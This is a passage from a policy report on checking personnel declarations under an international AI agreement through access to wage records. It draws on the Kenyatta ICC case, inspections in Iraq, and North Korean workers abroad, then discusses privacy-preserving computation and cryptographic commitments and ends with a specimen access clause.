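The ICC's *Decision on Prosecution's application for a finding of non-compliance under Article 87(7)* (2014) goes through the eight categories one by one.

| Records requested | What the prosecutors received | Kenya's explanation for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies and trusts** | Nothing | The registry could search only by company name or number |
| **Land transfers** | Nothing | The ministry needed the land's reference number and a copy of the title |
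| **Tax returns** | Worksheets summarising his income tax, and confirmation that he was not registered for VAT | The revenue authority did not keep the forms |
| **Vehicles** | Records of his own vehicles | The agency could not search for vehicles owned by connected companies |
| **Bank statements** | Three or four months, with his consent | None after the July ruling |
| **Foreign exchange** | Confirmation that the register showed no transaction above $10,000 in his name | None |
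| **Telephone records** | Nothing | Phone companies did not have to register customers at the time, and the call data required a court order |
| **Intelligence files** | Confirmation that there were none | Not applicable |

The tax records are the closest of these to wage records. The prosecutors wanted the returns because they might reveal which companies Kenyatta had an interest in, but the worksheets gave only his tax liability for various years between 1992 and 2012. The prosecutors asked for the returns repeatedly. Muigai did not say until October 2014, when the judges asked him directly, that the revenue authority extracted the figures it needed and did not keep the forms. The judges doubted this because a tax office may need the originals in a later dispute or fraud case. A verifier who asked for payroll filings and received a table of annual totals would have the same problem, because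 the totals would not name the employees.

Several of the other refusals were circular. Muigai said that Kenya could find the related records within 72 hours if the prosecutors supplied land reference numbers, vehicle registrations or telephone numbers, but the prosecutors were asking Kenya for those numbers. A verifier looking for an undeclared team would have the same problem if a tax office required each person's tax number first.

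The land ministry also wanted a personal tax number, and Muigai said he had no way of knowing Kenyatta's. The judges looked up the ministry's application form, which seemed to ask for the number of the person making the search. Even if the ministry did need Kenyatta's, the judges thought it unreasonable that the Kenyan government could not find its own president's tax number.

When the prosecutors requested foreign exchange records, Kenya at first asked for the names of the exchange firms that Kenyatta had used. The prosecutors then asked whether these firms had to report their transactions to the authorities. They did, for amounts above $10,000, and Kenya searched the register. This was the only category of records for which the judges thought Kenya had tried another source. A requester who knows how a country files its records can evidently get further than one who has only a right to ask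 for them.

Kenya's difficulties may have been partly genuine. It kept its roughly two million company records on paper until 2009, and the land minister said her ministry had lost over a million files in a reorganisation. But these problems don't easily explain the missing bank statements. Kenya supplied the few months of statements that Kenyatta had agreed to release, about a tenth of the period requested, and took no steps to obtain the rest. A lawyer for the victims also told the judges that Kenyatta had recently taken only four days to give Swiss prosecutors evidence in a separate fraud case.

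### Four years to a finding

On 3 December 2014 the judges concluded that Kenya had fallen short of good faith cooperation and had compromised the investigation. But they refused to make a formal finding or to refer Kenya to the Assembly of States Parties, where the court's member states meet.

Their reasons had a lot to do with the prosecution. The judges presumed that a state was acting in good faith unless the prosecution showed otherwise, and the prosecution had said it was in no position to challenge what the company and land registries told it. It had also been slow to complain. After a key witness withdrew, the prosecution conceded that it no longer had enough evidence for a trial and could only speculate about what the missing records contained. The judges did not want to prolong the case on that basis.

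Two days later the prosecutors withdrew the charges, as FIDH's *Kenyatta case dropped, impunity prevails in Kenya* (2014) reported, but kept the right to bring them again. They also appealed against the refusal to refer Kenya, and the appeal judges reversed it in August 2015, partly because the lower judges had confused Kenya's conduct with the strength of the case against Kenyatta.

The lower judges made the finding on 19 September 2016, four years and five months after the first request. According to ICC (2016), Kenya had apparently made no further progress in the previous 18 months. Since the case against Kenyatta was over, the judges hoped a referral would give Kenya an incentive to cooperate in other investigations.

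That incentive is hard to identify. According to the Coalition for the ICC's *Kenya referred to ASP for non-cooperation, but will states step up enforcement?*, no state had previously received such a finding for obstructing an investigation. Earlier referrals concerned failures to arrest suspects, and the Assembly had responded to them with press releases, letters and meetings. The Rome Statute specifies no penalty that the Assembly can impose.

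The Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Bureau on non-cooperation* (2016) proposed that members "take note" of the finding on Kenya, which they did that November. The case record for the ICC's *Second decision on Prosecution's application for a finding of non-compliance* (2016) shows that the court did not file its president's letter of referral until February 2017. The Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Bureau on non-cooperation* (2017) lists no steps to obtain the records. Its draft resolution for that year took note of a finding on South Africa and no longer mentioned Kenya. Kenyatta won a second term in 2017 and left office in 2022.

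Kenya had accepted a binding duty, and a court had confirmed the request and rejected the domestic law argument, but the court had no way to impose a serious penalty for refusing. The case may overstate the difficulty for a verifier, because few governments will have as strong a motive to resist as one whose president could go to prison, although a state with a secret AI project might.

The prosecutors had to prove Kenyatta's guilt to a criminal standard, so the gaps in the evidence helped him. The parties to an AI agreement would not need such strong proof before they reacted, and could treat a refusal to produce payroll files as grounds for suspicion or for suspending their own obligations.

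### Personnel files in Baghdad

In Iraq in 1991, inspectors searched for the records themselves. Thorne explains in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that Security Council resolution 687, adopted that April after Iraq lost the Gulf War, required Iraq to declare all its nuclear material usable in weapons and called on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect. In August, after Iraq had concealed parts of its programme, resolution 707 demanded full disclosure and unrestricted access to sites, equipment and records.

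The IAEA's sixth inspection in Iraq, from 22 to 30 September, was largely a search for documents. The chronology in the United Nations' *UNSCOM* says that inspectors found many documents about Iraq's efforts to acquire nuclear weapons. Iraqi officials took some of them back. When the inspectors refused to give up a second set, Iraq would not let them leave with it, and they stayed in the car park. The IAEA's *Photo Gallery 3, Inspection Findings 1991-1998* says the standoff lasted three days, while other accounts say four.

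Iraq complained to the Security Council on 24 September that the team had exceeded its mandate by photocopying the personal files of industrial and metallurgical staff, according to the UN's summary of the *Letter dated 24 September 1991 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (United Nations, 1991). The summary does not mention payroll. Staff files often include a person's grade or salary, but that is not enough to count the episode as a precedent for access to wage records.

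Iraq's legal argument looks weak, since resolution 707 covered records without excluding those about people. The files were also plainly relevant, because a weapons programme needs metallurgists to cast and machine the metal core of a bomb, and inspectors could use a list of them to decide whom to interview. The list could not show what the metallurgists were making, because making reactor fuel requires similar skills.

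The stronger evidence came from technical papers, including a secret progress report on Al Atheer, a site where Iraq was designing a bomb. According to a later United Nations inspection report, Iraqi officials answered questions about weapons development vaguely, especially when the questions drew on confidential reports from the September inspection. The team behind that report also found further evidence at Al Atheer that Iraq had invested heavily in weapons research.

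Iraq eventually let the inspectors leave with the documents. The president of the Security Council had responded to the detention with press releases, according to a chronology from the Washington Institute, an American think tank. Beyond these statements, Iraq faced pressure that Kenya did not. It was under severe economic sanctions, and the United States had defeated its army seven months earlier and was threatening to use force again. No agreement between the United States and China could rely on pressure of that kind.

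Governments can have a serious reason to withhold personnel files, because the people named in them may become targets. In 2007 a Security Council sanctions resolution publicly named Fereydoon Abbasi, an Iranian nuclear scientist. A bomb wounded him in Tehran in 2010, and Israel killed him in an air strike in June 2025. The attackers probably had better sources than a UN list, but other governments may well remember his case when a verifier asks them for names.

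#### A list that was far too short

Iraq later had to supply something very close to a personnel declaration. In November 2002, resolution 1441 gave inspectors the right to receive the names of everyone who was working, or had ever worked, on Iraq's chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes.

Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors for all of these programmes except the nuclear one, reported on the result in January 2003. Iraq had provided about 400 names for the chemical, biological and missile programmes, and then about 80 more. Inspectors in the 1990s had interviewed, or found in documents and other sources, more than 3,500 people connected with the same work, about seven times as many.

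Old records had shown that the list was badly incomplete, and a verifier would want wage records to expose the same kind of gap. But the old records could not show what the people left off the list were doing in 2003. After the United States and its allies invaded that March, their investigators found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme. Many of the people left off had presumably moved to other jobs years before. Up-to-date wage records might have shown who employed them, though a verifier would have had to trust files kept by Saddam Hussein's government.

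### North Koreans earning income abroad

North Korea sends workers abroad and takes much of their pay, some of which finances its weapons. In December 2017, after a North Korean missile test, the Security Council adopted Resolution 2397, which required every UN member to send home within two years all North Koreans "earning income" in its territory. Exceptions included people protected by refugee law. States had to submit an interim report by March 2019 and a final one a year later.

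The resolution did not tell states which records to use, though payroll files are a natural place to look for people who earn income, and it gave the UN no right to see any records. Russia counted work permits and reported that the number of North Koreans with valid permits fell from 30,023 to 11,490 during 2018, a drop of about 62 per cent. China reported that it had sent home more than half of its North Korean workers but gave no number, so nobody could compare its claim with other records. Most UN members never filed a final report.

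Other evidence made the Russian figures look less impressive. Russia's own border statistics showed a steep rise in 2019 in North Koreans arriving as students and tourists. The Security Council's sanctions monitoring panel suspected that many had come to work. Even an accurate count of work permits would not include someone on a student visa. Wage records might have included them if their employers reported their pay, but an employer breaking UN sanctions could easily pay in cash. Other North Koreans worked remotely under stolen identities, so a search for North Korean names would have missed them.

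In 2024 the panel cited one government's estimate that more than 100,000 North Koreans were working in about 40 countries, similar to the figure American officials had given for 2017. If both estimates are roughly right, the resolution had little lasting effect. But both come from governments with an interest in the matter, and North Korea closed its border for more than three years during the pandemic, so some workers could not have gone home even if their hosts had tried to send them.

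The experts could not make governments answer their questions about discrepancies. Russia, which by then was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate in March 2024, and the panel closed at the end of April. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team that October. It publishes evidence of violations, but neither Russia nor China has agreed to give it any records.

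## Drafting an access clause for verifiers

Kenya was able to argue for years about which records it held and whose permission it needed. An AI agreement could settle most of these questions in advance with an access clause that sets out the verifier's rights over wage records. The drafter's main decision is how directly the verifier can access the files.

### Five designs

Suppose again that a laboratory has declared 1,200 people and has 3,000 on its payroll. The verifier wants to confirm that the declared people work there, find undeclared colleagues, trace researchers who have left, and look for unusually high pay.

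The least intrusive design is a state certificate. The tax office compares the declaration with the payroll and certifies the result, so nobody else reads the file. But the verifier must trust the state, and the tax office does not know what the other 1,800 people do. Scher discusses a similar measure in which five or more employees from different divisions sign a statement that their organisation is doing no banned research. The measure borrows from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 American law under which executives can face criminal penalties for certifying false accounts. Tax officials could face the same penalties for signing false certificates, but a government that had told them to lie would be unlikely to prosecute them.

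Under a totals-only design, the state reports that the laboratory has 3,000 employees and perhaps how many are in each pay band. The verifier learns that 1,800 people are unaccounted for, but not who they are.

With hit/no-hit queries, the verifier names a person and an employer and receives a yes or no. This is enough to check the 1,200 declared people. The verifier can also ask whether anyone in the country still pays a researcher who has left, but finding out who pays would take a separate query for each possible employer. Queries cannot reveal a colleague whose name the verifier does not already have.

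Inspectors could instead read chosen payrolls at the tax office. This resembles a tax examination abroad, except that the verifier would not need a tax reason and the host could not decide what to show. The inspectors would see all 3,000 names, including those of cooks and lawyers.

Finally, the state could give the verifier a copy of the register. The verifier could then run every test as often as it liked without showing the state whom it was looking for. A copy limited to declared laboratories would expose fewer people but could not show where researchers went after they left.

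| Design | Tests it allows | What it exposes | How the state could cheat | Change in domestic law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State certificate** | All four in principle, but only on the state's word | Only the certified answer | Certify a false answer | Let the tax office run the check and report the result |
| **Totals only** | None fully, though a headcount can reveal a gap | A company's size and pay levels, and sometimes individuals in small groups | Leave people out or count them elsewhere | Little for broad totals, an exception to secrecy for single companies |
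| **Hit/no-hit queries** | Declared people, and partly researchers who left | Whether a named person has a particular job | Delete or invent records | An exception for yes-or-no answers |
| **Reading on site** | Declared people and undeclared colleagues, and the other two if inspectors can search the whole register | Names, pay and employers in the files they read | Prepare a false file or claim to have lost the real one | An exception for foreign inspectors and a right of entry |
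| **Copy of the register** | All four | The pay and employers of everyone in the copy, for as long as it exists | Alter the records before copying them | Broad exceptions to tax secrecy, and often to social insurance, data protection and state secrets law |

The best arrangement probably uses queries for routine checks and lets inspectors read a limited number of payrolls each year. Queries alone would miss undeclared colleagues, and a full copy of the records would expose millions of people who have nothing to do with AI.

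### Matching lists without disclosing them

An ordinary query shows the state whom the verifier is interested in. Secure multi-party computation could avoid this by letting several computers calculate a result together from data that none of them can read.

Suppose a tax office wants to protect a monthly salary of 3,000. It picks two random numbers, 4,217 and 9,105, then chooses a third, 9,678, so that the last four digits of their sum are 3000. It sends one number to each of three organisations that run the computers, called hosts. No host can work out the salary from its own number. The office splits the next month's salary of 3,500 in the same way, into 1,250, 6,480 and 5,770. Each host adds its two numbers and keeps the last four digits, which gives 5,467, 5,585 and 5,448. These add up to 16,500, whose last four digits, 6500, are the correct total for the two months. Comparing or sorting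 hidden values is harder because the hosts have to exchange many messages.

*Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) describes how Estonian statisticians used this technique on real tax records in 2015. Of the students who had enrolled in information technology courses since 2006, 43 per cent had dropped out by the end of 2012, and universities suspected that companies were hiring students too early. The education ministry had records of who had studied and the Tax and Customs Board had records of who had worked, but data protection and tax secrecy laws made it hard to combine them.

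The ministry first sent the students' identity numbers to the tax board, so the system would not have to process every taxpayer in the country. Each office then split its data into three parts on its own premises. The parts went to three hosts: the state's information systems authority, the finance ministry's IT centre, and Cybernetica, which built the software.

To link each person's rows, the system shuffled the rows and encrypted the identity numbers without revealing those numbers to any host. Equal numbers produced equal codes, so the hosts could group the rows by code. They processed 623,361 education records and 10,495,760 tax records. The analysts received only summary statistics. Bogdanov (2015), in *Smarter decisions with no privacy breaches*, explains that the hosts would run only queries in the agreed study plan.

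The study found that IT bachelor's students did not work more than other students, so early hiring was probably not the main reason they dropped out.

#### Four months for 16 days of computing

The two offices loaded their data in early March 2015, and the analysts' tables were ready on 17 June. The computing took 384 hours and 35 minutes, or about 16 days, and more than nine of those days were spent adding up each person's monthly income. An earlier test on a larger set of invented data took 60 hours, but the computers in that test were on one local network.

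Mistakes and broken connections caused further delays. The software treated a blank income field as unknown rather than zero, so most students appeared to have no income. Correcting this took six days of computing, and an analyst wasted another eight by accidentally rerunning the old version. The hosts also had to restart their servers about 25 times. A restart could take a whole working day because three organisations had to coordinate.

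A later mistake mixed up the codes for students who had graduated, dropped out or were still enrolled. The resulting graphs looked plausible, so the analysts noticed too late to correct them all before the hosts deleted the data on 1 July. A verifier using this method might make a similar mistake and accuse a state of hiding people, and nobody would be able to look at the rows to find the error.

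#### What Estonian officials required

Estonia's data protection inspectorate replied in January 2014 that the study needed no permit, because the hosts would not be processing personal data. The tax authorities were more cautious. The finance ministry's IT centre reviewed the source code and tested what an analyst could learn from the system. Its staff could not judge the cryptography, so they relied on other researchers' published reviews. According to Bogdanov, the tax board's internal oversight staff agreed in January 2015 to upload real records.

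The hosts also signed a contract not to pool their data. The IT centre, which was legally responsible for processing the tax data, could stop the study at any time by switching off its server. This arrangement probably reassured the tax board, but under an AI agreement it would let the inspected state stop a check that was going badly for it.

The inspectorate's opinion would not cover a verifier's queries. A later legal analysis confirmed that the Estonian design did not involve processing personal data, but warned that each new study would have to be checked to ensure that it published only summary statistics. A verifier would instead want to know whether a particular engineer works for a particular employer, and under American law the answer would be a disclosure regardless of how it was computed.

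Estonia has since used the method to study pupils with special educational needs, as Cybernetica's *Sharemind powers pairing sensitive data in new CentAR study* describes. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, ran the JOCONDE project from April 2024 to March 2026 to develop a cross-border version, which would let statistical offices in different countries compute results together without exchanging their data. Cybernetica carried out the work and delivered a specification and a small prototype, leaving the working system to future projects.

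#### Rival states as hosts

The two sides in an AI agreement and an international body could act as the three hosts. The verifier would enter its list of known researchers, and the inspected state would have to enter its whole wage register. The verifier could not shorten the register by first sending the tax office a list of the people concerned, as was done in Estonia, because the state would then know whom the verifier was looking for. A single quarter of American wage reports has more than ten times as many rows as Estonia's tax data, although Bogdanov and colleagues thought better programming could make the slowest steps up to ten times faster.

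The Estonian system was also designed for hosts that might be curious about the data but would all follow the protocol. Rival states would need a version that protects the data even when a host breaks the protocol.

Private set intersection, a narrower technique, reveals only the entries that two lists have in common. *Authenticated Private Set Intersection* (Gong, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a secure version cannot stop someone from adding invented entries to a list. American Social Security numbers have nine digits, so a dishonest verifier could list every possible number, fewer than a billion in all, and learn every number in the state's file. The agreement would therefore have to limit the length of the verifier's list.

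### False records

No form of encryption can correct a false wage register. If a state leaves 200 people out of the register before the computation begins, the computation will run correctly, but its result will omit them too.

A cryptographic commitment could at least stop the state from changing its register later. Suppose a register has four wage records. The state calculates a short code, called a hash, from each record. Any change to a record would produce a different hash. The state then combines the first two hashes into one, does the same with the other two, and combines the two results into a final hash. It gives only this final hash to the verifier.

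If the verifier later asks about the third record, the state shows that record, the hash of the fourth, and the combined hash of the first two. The verifier recalculates the final hash and checks that it matches. This structure is called a Merkle tree. Even with 150 million records, the state would need only about 28 hashes to prove that one record was included. It would also have to add a secret random number to each record before hashing it, or the verifier could guess likely salaries and test them. Gong and colleagues use Merkle trees to make both sides in a private set intersection use the lists they committed to.

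Arms control researchers have proposed using cryptographic commitments to verify weapons declarations. In Philippe, Glaser and Felten's *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019), a state commits to a complete declaration of its sites and weapons at the start and reveals it in stages. Under the scheme in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), each side can check selected entries in the other's inventory against commitments the other made earlier. Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar method for AI and compare it to a private blockchain.

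Weapons inspectors can visit a site and count what is there. The nearest equivalent for wages is to ask employees for their payslips and check that the committed register contains the same payments. This would catch a state that had removed ordinary staff from it, but not one that had removed only the hidden team, unless a member of that team came forward with a payslip.

### Why totals reveal too little

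Sharing totals looks like an easier way to protect privacy, and tax authorities already have rules for it. The OECD's *Guidance on the application of the confidentiality provisions of the Convention* (2021) covers statistics drawn from information that one tax authority has received from another. The receiving authority may give these statistics to outsiders if they do not identify any taxpayer, directly or indirectly, and if both states have consulted and agreed that releasing them would not harm tax administration. The states should keep a written record of the consultation. An update that the OECD Council approved on 18 November 2025 adds these rules to the commentary on the OECD's model tax treaty (OECD, 2025).

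The guidance does not govern what a state publishes from its own payroll files, but it is a good test of whether a total is anonymous. The headcount of one named laboratory fails, because the laboratory is itself a taxpayer. A total for twelve laboratories could also reveal one laboratory's headcount if the verifier asked again with that laboratory removed. If the first answer is 9,400 employees and the second is 8,100, the removed laboratory has 1,300. To prevent this, the state would have to fix the groups in advance, so the verifier could compare declarations only with whole-group totals.

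Hiding small groups can also remove much of the data. Estonia's tax board normally releases no income data for a group of fewer than three people. In a 2014 trial reported by Bogdanov, this rule excluded 54 per cent of master's students and 78 per cent of doctoral students. In a separate comparison with the encrypted study, the statisticians applied a groups-of-three rule only to the education data and lost 10 to 30 per cent of their sample. Extending the rule to the tax data would have removed 84 to 97 per cent. Anspal, Kaska and Seppo (2017), in *Using k-anonymization for registry data*, found that the grouped data gave substantially different estimates of how many students had jobs.

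People with unusual combinations of characteristics are the first to disappear from grouped data. Totals would therefore tend to hide researchers with rare specialisms and very high salaries, who are the people a verifier most needs to find.

The OECD's second condition would also let the inspected state veto each release. Under the guidance, states can avoid this by agreeing in advance to disclosures that form part of a multilateral review. The parties to an AI agreement could likewise agree in advance to release a fixed table of totals. The table would take little effort to add alongside queries, but it would be a poor substitute for them.

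### What the drafter must settle

The secrecy article of the Multilateral Convention is a useful model for limiting what the verifier may do with the records. It requires the receiving state to protect tax information as it protects its own, and it restricts use of the information to tax purposes. An AI agreement could instead restrict use to checking personnel declarations. The agreement should also override freedom of information laws, as the OECD's commentary does for exchanged tax data.

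Some of the officials who check declarations may come from intelligence agencies, so besides limiting the purpose, the clause should expressly forbid anyone to use the records for recruitment, intelligence or the prosecution of people named in them. A verifier who noticed that an engineer had underpaid tax would have to ignore it. A state could still prosecute a company director for falsifying a declaration, but would have to gather the evidence under its own law.

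The clause must cover more than the declared laboratories, since researchers may move to companies the verifier has never heard of. It should allow queries across the records of every employer, but let inspectors read only the payrolls of declared laboratories and of companies that other evidence points to. It should also cover payments to contractors. Records from the five years before the agreement would be valuable too, because the state had less reason to falsify them and they show where researchers used to work.

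The clause should let the verifier identify a person by full name and date of birth. It should bar a government from asking instead for reference numbers that only it can look up, as Kenya's did.

Deadlines should be short, particularly for visits. Ten working days seems reasonable to answer a query, but inspectors should be able to choose a payroll and read it within about three days, before anyone can prepare a convincing false version.

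Grounds for refusal are likely to be the hardest part to negotiate. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can request a challenge inspection of another member at short notice, and the inspected state cannot refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever requested one. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. A similar judge could settle disputes over payroll files. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself.

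A state will want to protect some staff whatever the agreement requires. It could replace their names with codes and let the inspectors meet a few of them in person. The clause should limit the number of codes, or the state could use them to hide a whole team.

The verifier and the tax office should both log who made each query, when and why. An independent auditor could compare the two logs and check that a sample of the queries concerned AI staff. The state itself should see only the number of queries, because the names in them would show whom the verifier suspected.

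Penalties for leaks need special wording because officials of international organisations usually have immunity from national courts. The clause should require the verifier to waive that immunity for anyone who leaks a record. Under the OECD's commentary, a state may also suspend assistance if its partner fails to keep information confidential. An AI agreement should leave the decision to suspend to the judge, because otherwise a state with something to hide could use a minor leak as an excuse to stop all checks.

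Employees should know from the start that a verifier may look at their records. Telling them about each query at the time would warn a hidden team, so individual notices could come two years later. Anyone whose record leads to an accusation should be able to see and correct that record sooner.

### Objections and replies

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) sets out the espionage argument against access. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections could distinguish a test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also use them to spy. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspections. Daley fears that AI will worsen this conflict between verification and secrecy, because better analysis can extract more secrets from the same data,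 including by combining the data with evidence about hiring. A state that fears this will disclose less, and its rival will then demand more access.

Daley proposes channels that reveal whether a state is complying and as little else as possible. The verifier would delete data after a fixed time, and the inspected state could audit what the verifier had kept. Hit/no-hit queries suit this approach well. But Daley concedes that nobody has shown that such a channel would work against a hostile state, and no channel can control what intelligence agencies learn elsewhere. Rivals can already read the names of researchers who publish, so the main new information in a wage file is about those who do not. A verifier needs to find these people, but they are also the ones a government most wants to protect, and no design can remove that conflict.

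Named scientists could also be in physical danger, as the attacks on Fereydoon Abbasi in Iran show. Much of this danger would come from the personnel declaration, which names people whether or not anyone checks it. A query about someone already on the list adds little danger, but reading a payroll adds more, so inspectors should work on the state's premises and take away only the names they need to ask about. Researchers may also have reason to fear their own government. Scher warns that states could misuse verification for political repression, and a list of researchers who have left declared laboratories would help a government put pressure on them.

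The last objection is that people will report less to tax offices that share their files. The IRS's release of addresses to ICE shows why they might worry. The risk is smaller for wages than for other income, because employers report wages and can deduct them from their profits. A laboratory might still move staff to contracts or foreign payrolls to avoid the verifier, which is another reason to cover contractors. Limiting access to records of AI work and banning other uses should reassure most taxpayers, if governments keep to the ban.

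### A specimen clause

The following text is an illustration and does not come from any treaty. The figures in brackets are starting points for negotiation.

> **Access to wage records**
>
> 1. Each Party shall allow the Verifier to check its personnel declaration against records of wages and payments to contractors, starting [five] years before this Agreement takes effect. The Verifier shall use the records for no other purpose.
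>
> 2. Within [30] days of the end of each quarter, each Party shall give the Verifier a cryptographic commitment to all the records it then holds.
>
> 3. The Verifier may make up to [10,000] queries a quarter, identifying each person by name and date of birth. Within [ten] working days, the Party shall state whether the person appears in the records and whether a named employer paid that person. The Parties shall use a method that conceals from the Party whom each query concerns.
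>
> 4. On [72] hours' notice, inspectors may read the payrolls of up to [20] employers a year on the Party's premises. They may record only the details they need to question the declaration.
>
> 5. A Party may refuse only a request that exceeds these limits. Secrecy under national law is not a ground for refusal. A Party may replace up to [50] names with codes if it lets inspectors meet the people concerned. The Judge shall decide any dispute within [14] days.
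>
> 6. No one shall use information obtained under this Article for recruitment, intelligence, or the prosecution of a person named in the records. The Verifier shall delete the information after [three] years.
>
> 7. The Verifier and each Party shall log every request for an independent auditor. Each Party shall make unauthorised disclosure a crime, and the Verifier shall waive the immunity of any official accused of it.
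>
> 8. Employers shall tell staff that the Verifier may check their records. Within [two] years of asking about a person, the Verifier shall notify that person. It shall let anyone whose record supports an accusation see and correct that record.
>
> 9. Each Party shall pass the laws it needs to carry out this Article before this Agreement takes effect.
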